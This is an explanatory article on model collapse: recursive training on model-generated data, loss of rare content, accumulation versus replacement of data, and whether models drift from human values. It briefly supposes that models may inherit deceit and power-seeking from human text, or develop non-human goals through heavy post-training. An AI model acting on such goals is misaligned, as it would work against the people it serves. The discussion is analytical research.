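# Model collapse, synthetic data and drift from human values

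## What is recursive training, and why might it move a model away from human values?

Recursive training means training each new AI model on data that earlier models produced. Researchers also study it in image generators, but most of the concern is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learned to write from human text, and new human text is running short. In *A Criminology of Machines*, the criminologist Campedelli (2025) describes AI companies approaching a "data wall", past which further human writing is scarce or redundant, and expects model-written text to fill a growing share of training sets.

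Most research on recursive training is about whether the models become less capable. A separate worry, which is harder to test, is that their preferences drift away from those of the people who wrote the original training data.

### How a language model learns

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In pretraining, developers run it over a large body of text (books, news, computer code, forum threads) and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions fit what came next. The resulting base model can continue almost any document plausibly. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that this simple task demands a lot of a model. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, it needs some representation of what each of them believes and wants.

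Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often of example conversations, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a person or a program gives each one a reward score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can strengthen kinds of answers that no person ever wrote.

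Synthetic data can enter at any of these stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says that models already write many of the questions and answers used in post-training, and grade the results. Lambert counts training data as synthetic if another model generated any part of it, so the term covers both a model's rewrite of a human article and a story written entirely by a model.

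Suppose a town keeps a notebook of what 1,000 residents eat for breakfast, with 600 entries for toast, 390 for cereal and 10 for rice porridge. The notebook is a sample of the human distribution, which is the range of things people write and how often they write each. Porridge, at one percent, is in the tail, which is made up of the rare items. A clerk fills a new notebook with 100 entries drawn at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and then discards the old one. The next clerk does the same with the new notebook. Each notebook is a generation. The first copy has a 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, chance of containing no porridge, and once porridge is missing, no later clerk can draw it.

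If the clerks go on long enough, only one breakfast remains. The procedure isn't biased against porridge, because each breakfast's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, which is 60 percent for toast, 39 percent for cereal and 1 percent for porridge. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, give the same limit for a language model that trains only on synthetic data. Researchers call deterioration over generations model collapse, a term Shumailov and colleagues made famous with an experiment published in *Nature* in 2024.

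### Possible goals and likely goals

The breakfast example doesn't involve values, so extending it to them needs an argument. The background to that argument is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) held that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a particular island.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His thesis is about what is logically possible, and he adds in a footnote that this does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system some chosen goal. The thesis therefore leaves open which goals a given way of training tends to produce.

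*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks the thesis more directly, calling it highly unrealistic to imagine an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because someone asked for paperclips. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Bostrom could accept this about organisms and still keep his logical point. But the objection is a reason to look at the process that produces a mind, which for a language model begins with predicting human text.

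The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* builds on this. The essay accepts orthogonality in the abstract but calls it misleading for the systems that companies now build. Human writing is full of evaluation. For example, a promise binds the speaker, and an excuse accepts a standard while explaining a failure to meet it. A model that predicts such writing well has to pick up what people treat as fair or harmful, and post-training then selects among tendencies that are already there. Bostrom had suggested that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motivations, but warned that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A language model is a much looser copy, made from writing, so the warning should apply to it at least as strongly.

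For contrast, Marks and colleagues cite programs that started from random numbers and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without any human games. Any goal-directedness these programs have did not come from imitating people.

The concern rests on the premise that a model trained on human text starts with goals close to human ones, and that weakening its link to that text may widen the range of goals it can end up with. Heavier reinforcement learning might weaken the link. Post-training now accounts for a growing share of capability gains, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. Marks and colleagues expect that scaling up post-training will give models more opportunity to develop goals that come from no human character, though they noticed no such weakening during 2025, when post-training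 grew a great deal. Synthetic data might also weaken the link.

Being "near human" is only modestly good, because models also inherit human faults. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* lists deceit, greed and power-seeking among the things a base model picks up from people, and the Cosmos Institute essay acknowledges that models inherit "all of us". The premise itself is plausible but unproven. By the essay's own test, it would be false if developers could align a system never exposed to human language, demonstrations or feedback as easily as they align a language model. The essay reports no such comparison.

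### The case for drift

Thakur and Hausenloy (2025) argue in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data* that without continual exposure to real human language and norms, models may develop values that diverge from what society expects, and that retraining on their own output may entrench the divergence. They report no experiment, and the works they cite for this danger date from 2011 to 2020.

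Campedelli gives the idea a mathematical form, in a toy model. At step $t$ the training data are a mixture:

$$D_t = \alpha_t D^{(H)} + (1-\alpha_t)\, D_t^{(S)}$$

Here $D^{(H)}$ is the human distribution, which stays fixed, $D_t^{(S)}$ is the synthetic data, and $\alpha_t$ is the human share, a number between 0 and 1 that falls over time. Developers train a model $M_t$ on the mixture, $M_t$ generates the synthetic data for step $t+1$, and the cycle repeats. To track the outcome, Campedelli compares the distribution of the model's observable behaviour, $B(M_t)$, with typical human behaviour, $B_H$:

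$$\delta_t = \mathrm{Dist}(B(M_t), B_H)$$

Campedelli claims that $\delta_t$ grows as $\alpha_t$ falls. The system may eventually reach a stable equilibrium that is not human-like, where training on its own output reproduces the same model and $\delta$ stays above zero. The only way to avoid this is with synthetic data that mimics human data perfectly, which Campedelli considers highly implausible.

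The growth of $\delta_t$ is a hypothesis that goes into this model; the equations do not prove it. A little arithmetic shows what it depends on. Suppose each round of training and generating adds an error of size $e$, always in the same direction, and human data dilute whatever deviation has built up. The deviation $x$ then follows

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + e$$

If the human share of the data, $\alpha$, stays constant, the drift settles at $e/\alpha$, where $e$ is the error from a single round. The drift is twice the single-round error when half the data are human, and ten times that error when a tenth are. It grows without limit only if the human share goes to zero, and if $e$ is zero there is no drift at any share. A model that copies well, though imperfectly, and keeps a fair amount of human data should therefore drift only a little. This fits the experiments that *When Sample Selection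 Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reviews, in which continued access to the original data anchors the distribution.

Campedelli extends the model to several AI systems that learn from one another's output, which is closer to a web with text from many companies' models. If every system can influence every other, even indirectly, a deviation that starts in one can reach them all. Campedelli expects this to compound the drift. It might, but combining output from different systems can also cancel errors that go in different directions. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It found that drawing synthetic data from more varied sources reduced the narrowing of a fine-tuned model's outputs.

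A bigger problem is that $\delta$ treats all differences alike, whether good or bad. A model that spells better than people do, or never insults anyone, differs from typical human behaviour. So an equilibrium that is non-human by this measure could be worse than the human starting point, better, or only blander.

### The case for an unbroken link

In the toy model, everything $M_t$ generates goes into the next training set. Real developers, by contrast, choose which model to sample, what to ask it for and which outputs to keep, and the rival hypothesis starts from these choices. Synthetic data derive from human data, because the model that generated them learned from people. People, or tools that people built, then select among the outputs. This selection is called curation.

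Thakur and Hausenloy warn of value drift but also propose synthetic data as the remedy. Developers would agree on target values with ethicists and other stakeholders, collect a small body of text that exemplifies them, have a model generate similar text, and discard whatever deviates. *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* (2024) goes further and describes a future in which developers instill only the values they want. On the narrower problem of collapse, Lambert associates the failures mostly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and writes that strong filters, varied teacher models and some human data largely avoid them.

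If this is right, $\alpha$ may be the wrong quantity to track, because the share of human-written text could fall close to zero while human judgement still determined what each generation learned.

Descent alone guarantees little, though. The last breakfast notebook descends from the first, but it lists only one breakfast. The outcome therefore depends mainly on selection, which preserves only what the selectors look at. A program that keeps code if it runs isn't designed to control anything else in the output. Thakur and Hausenloy also admit that agreeing on whose values the selectors should apply would be contentious, and that strict curation could cut a model off from diverse viewpoints.

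Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier AI assistants now enters pretraining data, so each new model can form its idea of an assistant partly from its predecessors. Pessimists will see Campedelli's closed loop in this, while optimists will see a tradition that developers can shape on purpose.

### Quality, variety and values

Arguments about synthetic data often fail to distinguish three kinds of change in a model. A model loses quality when it does its tasks worse. It loses variety when its outputs cover less of the range found in human data. Its values change when it shows different preferences, moral judgements or behavioural tendencies.

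Research on model collapse deals almost entirely with quality and variety. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. Some define it as rising error on real data, some as a distribution losing its shape, and one as a change in how much a model gains from additional data. None mentions values. The definitions also conflict. In one experiment, an image generator's error score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but another team concluded from the same curve that the model had avoided collapse, because they defined collapse as error that keeps growing.

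A model can lose variety while its average quality stays high, because rare items contribute little to an average. If 1 breakfast in 100 is porridge, a model that no longer produces porridge is still right about the other 99. To detect the loss, researchers have to measure error on rare items separately.

Narrowing and movement are also separate effects, as an example from Schaeffer and colleagues shows. They fit a bell curve to some data, draw a fresh sample from the curve, fit a new curve to that sample, and repeat. The spread shrinks toward zero, while the centre wanders and its expected squared distance from the true centre grows without limit. The shrinking spread does not cause that growing distance. If the horizontal axis were some moral attitude, the spread would describe how many views survive and the centre would describe where they lie on the axis, and measuring one would be a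 poor guide to the other.

The evidence on quality and safety behaviour comes from actual language models. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* reports that fine-tuning on synthetic data preserved the quality of a model's output but made the model less robust to adversarial inputs, which are designed to make it misbehave. Anyone who checked only quality would have missed the change. Fine-tuning on human text tended to lower both quality and robustness. Xie and Hu stress that a trait can also pass from one model to another without any deterioration. They distinguish inherited traits, which may be benign or harmful, from collapse, which is always a degradation.

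Distance from human behaviour is an equally ambiguous sign of drift from human values. The Cosmos Institute essay describes a March 2026 comparison of how well base and post-trained models predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In multi-round games, where people reciprocate and retaliate, base models predicted human choices better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. Post-training had moved the models away from what people do, but not necessarily away from what they value, since people do not endorse everything they do in the heat of a game.

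The three are still related. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* notes that low-resource languages and marginalised communities are often sparsely represented in the data. A loss of variety can therefore change whose values a model represents. But rare data also includes cruelty and fringe hatred, and a model that lost those would be gentler. Measuring how much variety a model has lost doesn't distinguish between these cases. To find value drift, researchers have to put the same moral and behavioural questions to successive generations of the model and compare the answers with those of people.

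## What happens when each model learns only from the one before it?

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Curse of Recursion* what would happen to future GPT models once language models had written much of the text online. They found that training on such text caused irreversible defects, which they first called "model dementia". After feedback that the name trivialised a medical condition, they changed it to "model collapse". They then published a revised version in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024).

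Their mathematics deals with replacement, in which each generation learns only from the newest synthetic data and developers discard all older data, including the human text. The clerks with the breakfast notebooks worked this way. Replacement is the harshest form of recursive training and the easiest to analyse.

### Early collapse, late collapse and their causes

Shumailov and colleagues divide collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has far less variance.

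The preprint adds that in late collapse, separate groups in the data can blur into one another. To show this, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small image generator on handwritten digits, then trained each new generator only on images from the one before it. By generation 20, the pictures looked like a blend of all the digits.

The *Nature* article traces collapse to three kinds of error. The main one comes from finite samples. A model generates a limited amount of text, which misses things by chance. This error vanishes only as the sample size goes to infinity.

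Limited expressiveness means that no setting of the model's internal numbers reproduces the true distribution. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data that form two separate humps will be wrong even with unlimited data. On its own, though, limited expressiveness adds error only at the first fit. The synthetic data from that fit follow a single bell curve, so the next single bell curve fits them perfectly.

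Imperfect learning means that training fails to find the best version of the model. The preprint did not list this error separately. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* analyses a case in which the learner uses regularisation, a standard technique that steers training towards simpler explanations of the data. Each generation simplifies what the previous one had already simplified, so the fitted distribution depends on fewer and fewer of the original's components, even with unlimited samples.

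The errors can cancel, but Shumailov and colleagues expect them to compound more often than not. *ForTIFAI* (2025) illustrates the compounding with a bell curve. One chain of generations used the standard formulas to estimate the curve from each sample, and another also added random noise to the estimates. The tails disappeared quickly in the noisy chain. The chain without added noise stayed closer to the original curve, though it too would eventually collapse.

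### How rare items disappear

Finite samples do harm even when a model learns perfectly. Suppose an item has probability $q$ and the model generates $M$ independent samples. The probability that the item is missing from all of them is

$$(1-q)^M$$

With $q = 0.001$ and $M = 1{,}000$, this is about 37 percent, the same as for the porridge, because the item again appears once on average. A model that learns by counting gives a missing item a probability of zero, so the item can't return.

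A developer who has only the synthetic data also cannot tell what is missing from them. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with two distributions, one with much fatter tails. Outcomes with a probability below about $1/M$ tend to drop out of a sample of size $M$, and without them the samples from the two distributions look the same.

An item that survives the first round can still disappear later. Its count moves up or down by chance in every round, and it can recover from any count except zero. As long as two or more items remain, there is some chance that the next sample will consist entirely of one of them. This chance may be tiny, but it never falls below a fixed minimum, because a sample of size $M$ can take only a limited number of forms. Over unlimited rounds, the sample is therefore certain to end up containing only copies of one item. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state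 because the process can enter it but never leave.

As with the breakfasts, an item's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, $q$. Copying is unbiased, so the item's expected share stays at $q$ in every round. Its share eventually becomes either 0 or 1, and its expected share can only be $q$ if it ends at 1 with probability $q$. If the items were opinions, one that appears in 10 percent of the texts would have a 10 percent chance of becoming the only opinion left, and the most common opinion would be the most likely to survive but could still disappear.

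How long all this takes matters a great deal in practice. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out the speed. Suppose a word occurs $\lambda$ times in the original data. Its probability of still being present after $k$ rounds is at least

$$1 - e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

The number $g_k$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$, so the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred at the start. For words in a corpus of a million words, the formula gives these chances of survival:

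| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost certain | almost certain | 86% |

A word that occurs once will probably disappear within a few generations, while a word that occurs 100 times will probably last more than 100 generations. Suresh and colleagues conclude that models take a long time to forget anything that occurs reasonably often. They tested the formula on Wikipedia text with n-gram models, which predict each word by counting what followed the previous few words. Each generation produced a million words, and the formula matched the share of the vocabulary that survived.

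This slow pace assumes that the model learns by something close to exact counting. Neural networks don't learn that way, and their other errors could speed up the loss. Language is also far more complicated than a list of word counts. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* points out that the more dimensions a distribution has, the harder it is for synthetic samples to cover its tails. A sentence made up of common words may express a thought that occurs only once in the corpus.

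### How a bell curve narrows and wanders

To see why the bell curve (also called a Gaussian) from the earlier example narrows and wanders, suppose the first curve has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each generation draws $n$ samples. The next curve's mean is the average of those samples, and its variance comes from the "unbiased" formula, which is right on average.

Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor:

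$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \sigma_t^2 \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

Here $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is a random number from the chi-squared distribution, whose average is $n-1$. The factor therefore averages 1, and the expected variance is still $\sigma^2$ after any number of rounds. But in almost every run, the variance shrinks to zero.

A simpler factor shows why. Suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1. But one round of each leaves $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ of the variance, and 100 rounds with 50 of each leave less than a millionth. Very rare runs with far more increases than decreases reach an enormous variance and keep the average across runs at its starting value. The chi-squared factor behaves the same way. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

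Large samples slow this down too. With $n$ samples per round, the variance in a typical run falls to a little over a third of its original value after about $n$ rounds. Suresh and colleagues prove a bound implying that with 100 samples per round, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 99 percent certain to be below a hundredth of its original value after about 3,700 rounds. With a million samples per round, the same guarantee takes about 37 million rounds.

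Meanwhile the mean wanders. The average of $n$ samples misses the current curve's mean by a random amount, whose expected square is the current variance divided by $n$. The next generation takes this mistaken average as its true mean and adds a miss of its own. Since the expected variance stays at $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error after $t$ fits is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu_t - \mu)^2\right] = \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

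With 100 samples per generation, this equals the original variance after 100 generations. Shumailov and colleagues note that to keep it finite indefinitely, developers would have to increase the sample size faster than linearly with the number of generations, perhaps with its square.

The *Nature* article measures the damage with the Wasserstein-2 distance, which reflects how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves its square is

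$$W_2^2 = (\mu_t - \mu)^2 + (\sigma_t - \sigma)^2$$

As the spread collapses, $\sigma_t$ goes to zero and the spread term approaches $\sigma^2$. The expected value of the spread term never exceeds $2\sigma^2$, while that of the mean term grows without limit. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' point that the distance diverges because the mean wanders, not because the tails are lost. They mistakenly give the limit of the spread term as zero, but their conclusion requires only that the term stay bounded.

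Shumailov and colleagues say that the approximation diverges "arbitrarily far" from the original. That is true of the average over all possible runs, but Suresh and colleagues show that the mean in any one run eventually settles at some finite value, because the steps get smaller as the spread shrinks. They plotted 25 runs from the same starting curve, with 100 samples per round. The spread shrank toward zero in every run, and the means settled in different places.

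For large $n$, about half of all runs end with a mean less than 0.8 standard deviations from the original, and about four in five end within two standard deviations, where 95 percent of the original data lay. A small number of runs end so far away that the average distance is infinite. If the scale measured a moral attitude, a collapsed line of models would usually end up with a single attitude that some people hold, but chance would determine which one.

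This random wandering also moves the mean less than a consistent bias would. After 100 random steps of equal size, the mean is typically only about 10 steps from where it began, because many of the steps cancel, while 100 steps in the same direction would move it the full 100. An error that repeats in every generation, such as a training method that always simplifies or a way of generating text that always favours the obvious, can therefore eventually move the mean further than sampling noise does, especially when samples are large.

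### The experiment with a language model

To test whether language models behave like these simple distributions, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million adjustable numbers. They took a version already pretrained on a large body of human text and fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

They measured its performance by perplexity, which reflects how surprised a model is by real text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a text has $N$ tokens and the model gives each actual token $w_i$ a probability $p(w_i)$ based on the tokens before it, then

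$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i)\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Fine-tuning lowered OPT-125m's perplexity on the Wikipedia text from 115 to 34, which shows that it had learned from the articles.

To make the next generation's training data, the researchers cut the original articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model write the 64 tokens that followed each block. They then trained the next model on this synthetic dataset, which was the same size as the original. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

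In one setting, later generations trained only on synthetic data, with five passes over the data each time. Shumailov and colleagues report that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points from 34, a serious decline in performance, but stayed far below the models' starting point of 115. In the other setting, every generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. This is early evidence that a little human text greatly reduces the decline, but the two settings also differ in training length, because the models in the second made ten passes over the data instead of five.

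The losses didn't keep growing, either. Schaeffer and colleagues read the curves as showing that perplexity rose at first, then fell somewhat and levelled off between 12.5 and 50 percent above the first model's. The theory predicts complete collapse only in the limit of infinitely many generations, and the experiment had only nine. The preprint acknowledges that fine-tuned models show only early signs of collapse. The *Nature* article says that collapse occurs, and infers from the trend that the generated text would probably converge on a single output.

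The runs without human data still relied on human writing. In every generation, the prompts came from the original Wikipedia articles, and each model was built on one that had been pretrained on human text. If each model instead started from random weights and wrote without human prompts, the models might deteriorate faster.

### More typical text and new mistakes

Perplexity on real text measures how well a model predicts human writing, but not how the model's own writing changes. To study that change, Shumailov and colleagues used the first model, which was trained on the real articles, to score the text that later models generated. More and more of this text was highly predictable to the first model, but a growing number of sequences were so improbable that it would never have produced them.

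Finite sampling can explain why the text becomes more typical, since rare text can be missed in each sample. It explains the strange sequences less easily, because sampling alone can't introduce new text. Those sequences probably come from limited expressiveness or imperfect learning, either of which can lead a model to give some probability to text that people wouldn't write. Once such text gets into the training data, the next model learns it as if it were real. A line of models can therefore become blander and more error-prone at the same time.

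The best-known example begins with a passage about English church towers built before 1360. The first model continued it with a paragraph on revival architecture. The next model's continuation was about St. Peter's Basilica "in Rome or St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires". In the supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a sample from generation 3 twice places the basilica in the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages. By generation 9, the continuation was about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

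The sample is memorable, but it follows a single prompt and is easy to overrate. The first model, which had not been trained on synthetic data, was already unreliable. It described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". A model as small as OPT-125m has little accuracy to lose, and the sample can't show how a stronger model would decline.

The jackrabbit passage also shows the repeated phrases that filled the generated text, a common fault in text generators. Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition alone was causing the damage by adding a penalty for it. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, because the models avoided repeats by producing less suitable continuations, and their successors were trained on those. Repetition was therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but the penalty had also distorted the data in a new way.

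A similar problem affects the main experiment, because its models generated text by beam search. A five-way beam search keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step, extends them, and returns the one with the best score. This method favors likely text instead of sampling text in proportion to its probability. If a clerk filled in the breakfast notebook by choosing the most probable set of 100 entries, the first copy would list toast 100 times, with no porridge and no cereal, even though cereal was at 39 percent.

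The mathematical results assume random sampling, but beam search cuts off the tails in every generation, even if the model has learned them perfectly. This consistent bias accumulates quickly. The shift toward typical text therefore combines two effects, one from training on synthetic data and one from generating those data with a method that favours probable text. The repetition test can't separate these effects because generating text with a penalty on repeats isn't random sampling either.

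The evidence is also limited because the experiment fine-tuned existing models rather than training them from scratch. Shumailov and colleagues write that they could easily reproduce their results with larger language models in settings other than fine-tuning. They chose not to because of the carbon emissions from training even one moderately large model, and they say their small experiments already took weeks. They call collapse universal across families of machine-learning models, but for large language models trained from scratch, this was a prediction based on theory and much simpler systems. Like most research on collapse, the experiment also did not test what happens to a model's values.

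Shumailov and colleagues expected model collapse to give a "first mover advantage" to companies that had collected web text before language models filled the web, and they called for ways to tell human text from synthetic text. But the older text still exists, and developers can keep training on it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* observes that the early studies largely assumed that new data replace old data, when it is arguably more realistic to assume that data accumulate.

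## Does keeping human data prevent collapse?

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which every model trains on the original data plus everything that earlier models generated. They consider even accumulation a pessimistic scenario, because the synthetic text is unfiltered and no new human writing is added. Accumulation still prevented runaway damage in most of their experiments.

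### Experiments that kept the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. Each model then generated a new dataset as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on the old and new stories together. Every model started from random weights, so earlier pretraining could not help it, whereas it could help the OPT-125m models used by Shumailov and colleagues.

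For the smallest model, the losses they report correspond to these perplexities:

| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 6.2 | 5.7 | not run |
| Replacement, with the dataset growing as fast as under accumulation | 6.2 | 8.8 | not run |
| Replacement | 6.2 | 10.9 | 18 |
| Replacement, with generation favouring likely words | 6.2 | about 340 | about 19,000 |

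Larger models showed the same pattern over four generations. The earlier experiment used beam search, which left open whether biased generation had caused the damage. In every row but the bottom one, the models sampled words in proportion to their probability, and replacing the data still did damage, so biased generation can't be the whole cause. The bottom row shows that biased generation makes the damage from replacement far worse. When data accumulated instead, perplexity was still about 5.8 at generation 4, even with biased generation.

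Accumulation led to a slight improvement, but the fourth model had four times as much text as the first and trained for four times as many steps. Extra training on the original stories might have helped as much. The amount of text doesn't explain the stability, though, because perplexity rose when equally large datasets contained only the newest synthetic stories.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the "real" data in this experiment. The experiment therefore shows what happens when developers keep an original dataset, which need not be human. Stories for small children also probably have much thinner tails than human writing in general.

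Results for other kinds of data were mostly similar. A model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules held steady for eight generations under accumulation. An image generator trained on photographs of faces did less well. Under replacement, it ended up producing a single kind of face. Its error rose much more slowly under accumulation but still rose, and glasses and accessories seemed to disappear from the generated faces. The model could still reproduce glasses when the researchers gave it a photograph that contained them, so it had not lost the ability to represent them.

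### Why the error stops growing

A model that only estimates an average shows why accumulation works. Suppose human answers on some scale have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The first model takes the average of $n$ human answers, $m_1$, which misses $\mu$ by a random error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. It then generates $n$ answers centred on $m_1$ with variance $\sigma^2$. By chance, their average misses $m_1$ by $\varepsilon_2$.

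The second model averages all $2n$ answers. Half of them average $m_1$ and the other half average $m_1 + \varepsilon_2$, so its estimate is $m_1 + \varepsilon_2/2$. By round $i$, there are $i-1$ old batches, which together average $m_{i-1}$, and one new batch, which averages $m_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i$:

$$m_i = \frac{(i-1)\,m_{i-1} + (m_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i)}{i} = m_{i-1} + \frac{\varepsilon_i}{i}$$

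The new batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data, so only $1/i$ of its error gets through. Variance is measured in squares, so round $i$ adds $\sigma^2/(n i^2)$. The errors are independent, and their variances add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(m_t-\mu)^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The sum $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ approaches $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, and stays below it. Under replacement, every error carries over in full, so the total is $t\sigma^2/n$, as already found for the bell curve. If the synthetic datasets used for replacement keep growing, with $n \times i$ samples in round $i$, the errors shrink as $1/i$. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, but very slowly.

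With 100 samples per batch, the expected squared errors, in units of $\sigma^2$, are:

| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Replacement with growing datasets | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.075 |
| Accumulation | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The human share of the accumulated data falls towards zero, reaching 1 percent after 100 rounds and 0.1 percent after 1,000. Accumulation works anyway because the dataset also keeps the early synthetic batches, which came from models that were still close to the human data.

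Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same result for linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each of $d$ features by a weight and adding up the results. They fit the weights to $n$ real examples, use the fitted weights to produce new labels for the same inputs, add fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and repeat. For features that are independent and equally variable, and with $n$ at least $d+2$, the expected errors on real data after $t$ rounds are

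$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\cdot t, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had established the replacement formula earlier. Dey and Donoho showed in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) that the bound extends from linear regression to a broad class of standard statistical models when samples are large.

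### Training on a fixed budget

Under accumulation, the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first, and developers may not be able to sustain this growth indefinitely. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement and accumulation with a third procedure, in which all data stay in a growing pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size from it.

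They first confirmed the contrast between replacement and accumulation in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used as evidence of collapse. One was the bell curve. When models must estimate its spread as well as its mean, accumulation still stops both the narrowing and the wandering. The expected squared error of the mean approaches

$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

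For $n=100$ this is again about $0.016\,\sigma^2$, so the curve keeps more than 98 percent of its variance on average. Another experiment fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. Loss on real data rose over the generations under replacement but not under accumulation.

With a fixed budget, the error was higher than under accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it typically levelled off. Kazdan and colleagues found this in five settings, including language models pretrained on TinyStories, but didn't prove that it must happen. The example of the mean suggests why the error levels off. Each model now misses the pool's average by its own sampling error, but that error gets back into the pool only through one batch, which is a shrinking fraction of the total. With $n=100$, the squared error levels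 off at about $0.029\,\sigma^2$, a little under twice the figure for full accumulation.

They also fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model on many mixtures of human and synthetic data to test whether the number of human examples matters more than their share of the dataset. Both mattered. On its own, the number explained 59 percent of the variation in loss, and the share explained 34 percent. With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones helped. With more human examples, adding synthetic data almost always hurt, and removing all the synthetic data could help more than doubling the human data. Accumulation can therefore keep the damage from growing without limit and still leave a model worse than one trained on the human data alone.

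### Strong model collapse

The most pessimistic result on mixed data comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They conclude that a synthetic share as small as 1 in 1,000 can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Their theory covers a single round of linear regression on a mixture of human data and data from a flawed source. With $n$ examples, $d$ features and a synthetic share $p$, the error in the simplest case is approximately

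$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

Here $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic source is from the truth. More data shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't affect the second, so the error can't fall below $p^2c^2$.

The formula gives such a floor for every synthetic share above zero, so 1 in 1,000 is an example, not a threshold. The floor is very low when the share is small, and at 1 in 1,000 it is a millionth of $c^2$. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ both equal 1, the ordinary error falls to the level of the floor only once the dataset has a million examples per feature. At a synthetic share of 10 percent this takes 100 examples per feature, and at 50 percent it takes four.

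This doesn't contradict the result for accumulation, because the two theories let different quantities grow. Dohmatob and colleagues fix the quality of the synthetic source and let the dataset grow without limit, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues fix the batch size and let the number of generations grow. In the second setting, a larger batch gives a better first model and therefore better synthetic data, and the $\pi^2/6$ bound shrinks towards zero as $n$ rises. The floor is a problem when a growing dataset keeps taking in text from a source that doesn't improve.

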